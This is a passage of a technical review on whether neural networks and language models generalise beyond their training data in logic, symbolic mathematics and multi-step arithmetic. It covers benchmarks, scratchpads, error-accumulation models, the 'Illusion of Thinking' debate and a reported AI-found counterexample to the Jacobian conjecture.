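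Changing only the format of the answers caused the largest drop. Truth probes also failed when familiar content appeared in an unfamiliar form. Pushing the model back towards the average path of correct solutions raised its accuracy on six-step problems from 75.4% to 83.0%, so the geometry has some influence on the answer. It made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer.

### Proofs deeper than any in training

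Researchers can test the reasoning itself by giving a network deeper proofs than it trained on. Suppose A and B are facts, and the rules are "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D". The first round of applying rules gives C and the second gives D, so the proof of D has depth 2. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) distinguishes this depth extrapolation from length generalisation, because a question can need more rounds of reasoning without being much longer.

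Early results were encouraging. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners* (2020), Clark, Tafjord and Richardson trained transformers on rules written in English, and they handled proofs deeper than those in training. But in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023), Zhang and colleagues found that BERT could be almost perfect on held-out problems from one random generator and fail on problems from another, although both generators used the same kind of logic. The networks had learned statistical cues. In one such set of problems, for example, statements that occur more often in the rules are more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43.

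Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, removed most of these hints by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which cut that correlation to 0.08. They trained transformers on proofs up to depth 6. Within that range, networks that answered directly came to match networks that wrote out every step as the number of layers increased, up to 128, even on problems from a different generator. On proofs of depth 7 to 12, the direct answers remained worse. In 8-layer networks, the most helpful change to the training raised direct accuracy by 18.9 percentage points within the trained depths, 5.3 points beyond them, and only 0.6 points when the deeper problems also contained more statements.

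A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of reasoning steps. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes transformers that can repeat their layers, like the looped networks for addition. On one task, which was to tell whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another, their accuracy was perfect up to 1.6 times the training depth and then collapsed. An ordinary transformer with several times as many weights could handle one extra link. On logical expressions, the repeating transformers were still above 90% accuracy at 1.75 times the training depth. Repeating layers helps, but it extends the range far less here than it did for the best networks in arithmetic.

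Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily help either. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), small models trained only on one- and two-step tasks failed completely on three-step tasks. They still failed after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones.

Even within the training range, generalisation can depend on the depth of the derivation. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers on artificial worlds with 1,024 states in which the order of two actions makes no difference. This law implies many moves that the training data leave out. Some follow directly from moves in the data (depth 1), while others follow only from moves that must themselves be derived first. Transformers trained on pairs of successive moves recovered 95% of the missing moves at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15%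 at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. From depth 5 they did no better than chance.

A network with a single shape for the whole domain should do no worse on longer derivations. The modular-addition networks had such a shape and filled in nearly their entire table. These transformers seem instead to have extended the law a short way from the examples, as the interpolation view predicts, with distance measured here in logical steps.

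### Integrals and matrices

Algebra has exact rules, and a program can check its answers, so it is easy to produce millions of training examples. Lample and Charton (2019) did this for integration in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. In their backward method, they picked a random function, differentiated it, and gave the network the derivative as the problem. If they picked x · sin(x), for example, the problem was to integrate sin(x) + x · cos(x). In their forward method, they picked a random problem and kept it if a computer algebra program could solve it.

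The table shows the accuracy of their transformers when they counted a problem as solved if any of 50 candidate answers was right.

| Trained on | Forward problems | Backward problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward problems | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward problems | 27.5% | 99.7% |

Each network's scores are excellent on held-out problems of the kind it was trained on but poor on the other network's kind, although the rules of integration are the same for both. Backward problems tend to be long with short answers, and forward problems tend to be short with long answers. Training on both kinds and a third largely removed the gap.

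*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2022) reports failures after much smaller changes. A trained network could integrate 30cos(39x) but not 17cos(83x), which takes the same single step. It also failed on some sums of functions that it could integrate one at a time. Some of the changes used coefficients larger than those in training, so this is partly an out-of-range test, but larger coefficients would not matter to a student who knew the rule.

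Charton's *Linear Algebra with Transformers* (2021) explains part of the pattern. He trained networks to compute eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain directions. Networks trained on matrices of independent random numbers did badly on matrices whose eigenvalues had a different distribution, such as all positive eigenvalues. Networks trained on matrices whose eigenvalues included more extreme values also worked on several other distributions, including matrices of independent random numbers.

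In *What Is My Math Transformer Doing?* (2022), Charton takes this as evidence that transformers do more than interpolate between memorised examples. It is certainly evidence that the choice of training examples can matter more than their number. But a distribution with extreme values already covers much of what narrower ones contain, so generalising from it to them may require less extrapolation than the change of distribution suggests.

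Large language models now do far better than these specialised networks on varied problems, but they have the same weakness. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) changed details of 100 university-level problems, such as integrals, limits and differential equations, to make 35,368 variants. The integral of x²eˣ, for instance, can become the integral of x²e^(Fx), which needs the same method. Other variants contain numbers of up to 10 digits, or complicated expressions that equal 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the researchers told the models not to run code.

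| Model | Original problems | Extra symbols | Changed numbers | Disguised 1s | All variants and originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |

Across all models, the average score fell from 74.6% on the originals to 46.8% overall. The size of that drop depends heavily on the mix of problems, because more than half of the set uses disguised 1s, and few people would write such problems. The simplest variants are more informative. Inserting a few factors of 1 lengthens some problems by only 3–4% and doesn't change the mathematics, yet in some cases models lost half or more of their correct answers.

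Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with extra symbols than with changed numbers. A method that solves a problem for every F also solves it for F = 57, so this suggests that the model does not always apply the general method it has. Memorised answers explain only part of the drop in performance. When Shalyt and colleagues put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, three weaker models improved by 2, 27 and 43.5 percentage points on the simplest variants, but by at most 6.8 points on harder ones.

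The strongest models' scores fell much less than the others', and the difference was larger than their higher starting scores would predict. These models all date from 2025, so current frontier models may well lose even less. The scores cannot show whether a better internal map of algebra explains the smaller losses, because the benchmark records only answers, and these models write out long calculations first.

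## Whether written steps and outside tools change the answer

A model that writes out a calculation before it answers uses many forward passes and can reread what it has written. Some systems also compare several attempts or run a program. A correct answer then depends on the whole system, so it is weaker evidence about whether the network's geometric representations generalise. The set-ups differ mainly in where they store intermediate results.

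| Set-up | Where the intermediate results are | What keeps them exact |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The network's vectors | Nothing outside the network |
| Written steps | Tokens in the text | The fixed vocabulary, though a token can be wrong |
| Written steps with checks or votes | Tokens in the text | The vocabulary, and a program that rejects some answers |
| Code | The computer's memory | The programming language |

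### Why a written carry is exact

A model that answers 58467 + 41535 = 100002 from left to right, without written steps, has to start with a 1. That digit is correct only because a carry from the units column passes through four columns that each sum to 9. The model's noisy internal estimate therefore has to separate a carry potential of 1.00002 from the 0.99999 of 58467 + 41532. A model that writes out the school method avoids this problem because it adds one column at a time, starting from the right.

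| Column | Digits | Carry read | Total | Digit written | Carry written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7, 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 6, 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8, 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 5, 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row needs only two digits and a carry. Writing the carry also removes small errors. Suppose the network's internal value for a carry of 1 is 0.93. If the network passed this value on internally and lost another 0.07 at every column, the value would be closer to 0 than to 1 after eight columns. If it writes the token "1" instead, the next step looks up the embedding of "1", which is the same vector whether the internal value was 0.93 or exactly 1. Writing the carry doesn't correct large errors. If the internal value drops to 0.4 and the model writes "0", every later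 step reads the carry as exactly 0.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave this rounding as one reason to train transformers to write their steps in a "scratchpad". Another reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do more work on a longer problem only by writing more tokens. Theorists have since proved that, with unlimited precision and as many written steps as it needs, a transformer with the right weights can solve any such task perfectly, though training may not find those weights.

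### Scratchpads on longer problems

Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights to add numbers of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to do so, while models without one failed at every size tested. On numbers of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one became steadily more accurate as their size increased. This success extends only two digits beyond the training range. Scratchpads also need enough training examples. With only 374 programming problems to learn from, a model predicted a program's output correctly 10% of the time when it answered directly and 5% when it traced the program line by line.

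In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested scratchpads on parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. The model writes the running parity after each bit, so for 01101 it writes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Models fine-tuned this way did well at the training lengths but badly on longer strings, where they made mistakes even in the early steps that they had got right on shorter strings. The rule for each step is the same at any length, so Anil and colleagues infer that attention was not picking out the right bit. The scratchpad did not prevent this fault, which is the same as misaligning a column in addition.

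Showing the method in the prompt worked better than training on it. A model with 128 billion weights, given a few short worked examples about people flipping a coin, solved problems with up to 20 flips fairly accurately. The wording may have helped, because every flip had its own number and a person's name, which the model repeated as it wrote. These labels would work like place-value labels in addition. On a second task, tracking the values of variables in a short program, fine-tuning with examples in the prompt generalised no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

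### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Errors per step | 100 steps right | 1,000 steps right | 10,000 steps right | Steps at 50% success |
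|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% hardly looks different on a short test, but it can work for ten times as long.

Real models depart from this formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce a similar result, but the rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The model made more new mistakes when the text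 contained more old ones, even though a turn counted as right if the model correctly added the new number to a wrong total. Larger models were no less prone to this.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer at once, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Among other models from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

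Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a fixed, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose that slight errors in attention accumulate over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise level r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 and a problem of length c it reduces to

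accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The next table compares it with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, a model appears to master a task and then suddenly lose the ability, even though it follows the same rule throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted in nearly every case but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula fitted again when the prompt made Gemini follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, so they suspect that the model normally uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

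A good fit is only indirect evidence about attention. They did not look inside the models, and a version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. A second experiment supports their explanation better. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that each digit had a label for its place, such as x³. Its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

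### "The Illusion of Thinking"

These results bear on a dispute about whether reasoning models can reason at all. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, gave such models puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

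Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to zero on larger stacks. As the stacks approached the size where accuracy reached zero, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

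*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the tests. One objection is that long solutions don't fit within the 64,000-token output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. But Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before 12 disks, and suggests that the models cut their answers short because they estimated that the full solutions would be too long.

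The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no cut-off answers in its tests with up to eight disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

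Lawsen correctly objected that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study had counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, noting that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when a model has to search for a solution.

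The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search, because a simple rule gives the disk for every move. The disk depends on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when it is written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the player moves the third-smallest disk. Raju and Netrapalli gave the models this rule and asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve their formula predicts. They conclude that the models fail at executing the rule rather than at finding it.

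This is probably most of the explanation, but not all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. If errors only accumulated with the number of moves, the first 50 moves should be about equally hard in both puzzles. The model may have applied its method differently at different sizes, as Gemini seems to do when adding numbers.

### A million moves without an error

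If models fail when they repeat a step, one remedy is to check each step separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system makes a fresh call to a language model for each move and supplies only the information needed for that move, so old mistakes and irrelevant text cannot mislead the model. It also discards answers in the wrong format, because they are more likely to contain a wrong move.

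For each move, the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the vote picks the wrong one is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

At p = 0.99, a model working alone would probably make a mistake within 100 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model got some move wrong more than half the time, more voting would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

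Small models without long reasoning were good enough for this. Like Wei's multiplication network, the system repeats a local step many times, but it relies on much that is outside the model. The researchers chose how to divide the task, and a program passed the state of the puzzle from one call to the next and counted the votes. The result shows that the models had a reliable rule for one move that also worked unchanged in longer puzzles, but not that a model could organise a million moves by itself.

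### Tools and the people who use them

A model that writes code doesn't have to repeat the step itself. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen notes that the trials were too few for firm statistics. The computer then runs the program, which prints all 32,767 moves without error.

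Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else, just as a student who integrates with software has not shown that they understand integration. They are right that running the program doesn't show whether the model can track disks. But writing a correct program requires a general description of the solution, which covers any number of disks. A model can evidently have the rule in a form that it can write down but cannot reliably follow for hundreds of steps.

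Simpler tools also help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained recurrent networks, which have a memory of fixed size, to use an external memory they could read and write. The networks then solved logical problems on graphs of up to 1,000 linked points, more than in training. They generalised less far on the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

Whether such successes count for neural networks or for symbols depends on one's view of the mind. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen (2026) argues that people have to learn to manipulate symbols by exact rules. They do so with effort, by writing equations and following procedures on paper, and with practice they can do a rough version in their heads. He thinks the same is true of networks. In his view, symbol systems are useful tools for both, but the intelligence lies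 in seeing which step to try next, which depends on patterns and intuition. He traces the idea to the connectionists of the 1980s, who described reasoning on paper as a series of easy pattern-recognition steps.

His evidence about people comes partly from his own research, in which he taught participants about cyclic groups, the structure behind modular addition, and asked them to judge general statements about such groups. Their answers were close to guesswork. Professional mathematicians also publish faulty proofs, which would be surprising if human reasoning followed exact rules. For AI, he points to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal level using Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, after people had translated the problems into it. A year later, a system that reasoned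 in ordinary language reached gold. The later system also used a newer model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping Lean.

A small network trained by Bai and colleagues learned to multiply four-digit numbers without the written steps it had started with, which gives some support to the claim that networks partly internalise symbol systems. Because the network multiplied only four-digit numbers, this is evidence that a network can absorb a procedure for problems of one size, but not that the procedure works on other sizes.

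Supporters of neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs, credit the same successes to symbols. Lampinen rejects this interpretation, but there is a good case for it. When addition is written out, the carry is exact because it is a symbol from a fixed list. In the Tower of Hanoi, reliability improved because a program counted votes or printed moves. Without these aids, the network has only the noisy estimates that limit it in a single pass. Marcus similarly said that a network with a register and a copy operation implements symbol manipulation.

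The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether the process that chooses the next step is itself a symbol system. Success with tools can't settle this, because a network could write correct steps using either good intuitions or hidden symbols. The neurosymbolic argument is stronger on exact generalisation, because the longest extensions beyond the training data all rely on discrete states outside the network's vectors or on rounding the vectors. Lampinen's view fits better where nobody knows the steps in advance, as in mathematical research.

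### New results in mathematics

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around a point, and if it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never locally flattens or folds space. According to the conjecture, every map of this kind can be reversed by another polynomial map. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

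(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these points, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of its image is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

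The result is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can check the points and the determinant with algebra. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman have confirmed it. The original two-dimensional version remains open, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

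Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. NDTV's account is based on the company's announcement. A long argument in ordinary language is generally harder to verify than a formula because experts have to read it. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, provided the formal statement matches the original problem.

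The Jacobian result refutes the blanket claim that neural systems cannot solve problems outside their training data. Nobody had found a counterexample before, so the model can't have memorised one. According to Lampinen, Tao considered it very unlikely that brute-force search would have found this one. The result counts as interpolation only if that term includes new combinations of familiar algebra that experts had missed for 87 years.

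Finding the formula doesn't show that a smooth map inside the model extrapolated. The formula contains no number larger than 4 and uses only ordinary operations, so it is a new combination rather than a value or length beyond the training range. Lampinen also notes that the full details of the method are not public, and that the model probably wrote equations or even programs along the way. A search for a counterexample needs only one success, since checking eliminates the failed attempts, while a long sum needs every carry to be right. A model that tried enough combinations and checked them could therefore have found the formula even if its internal representations were reliable only for familiar expressions.
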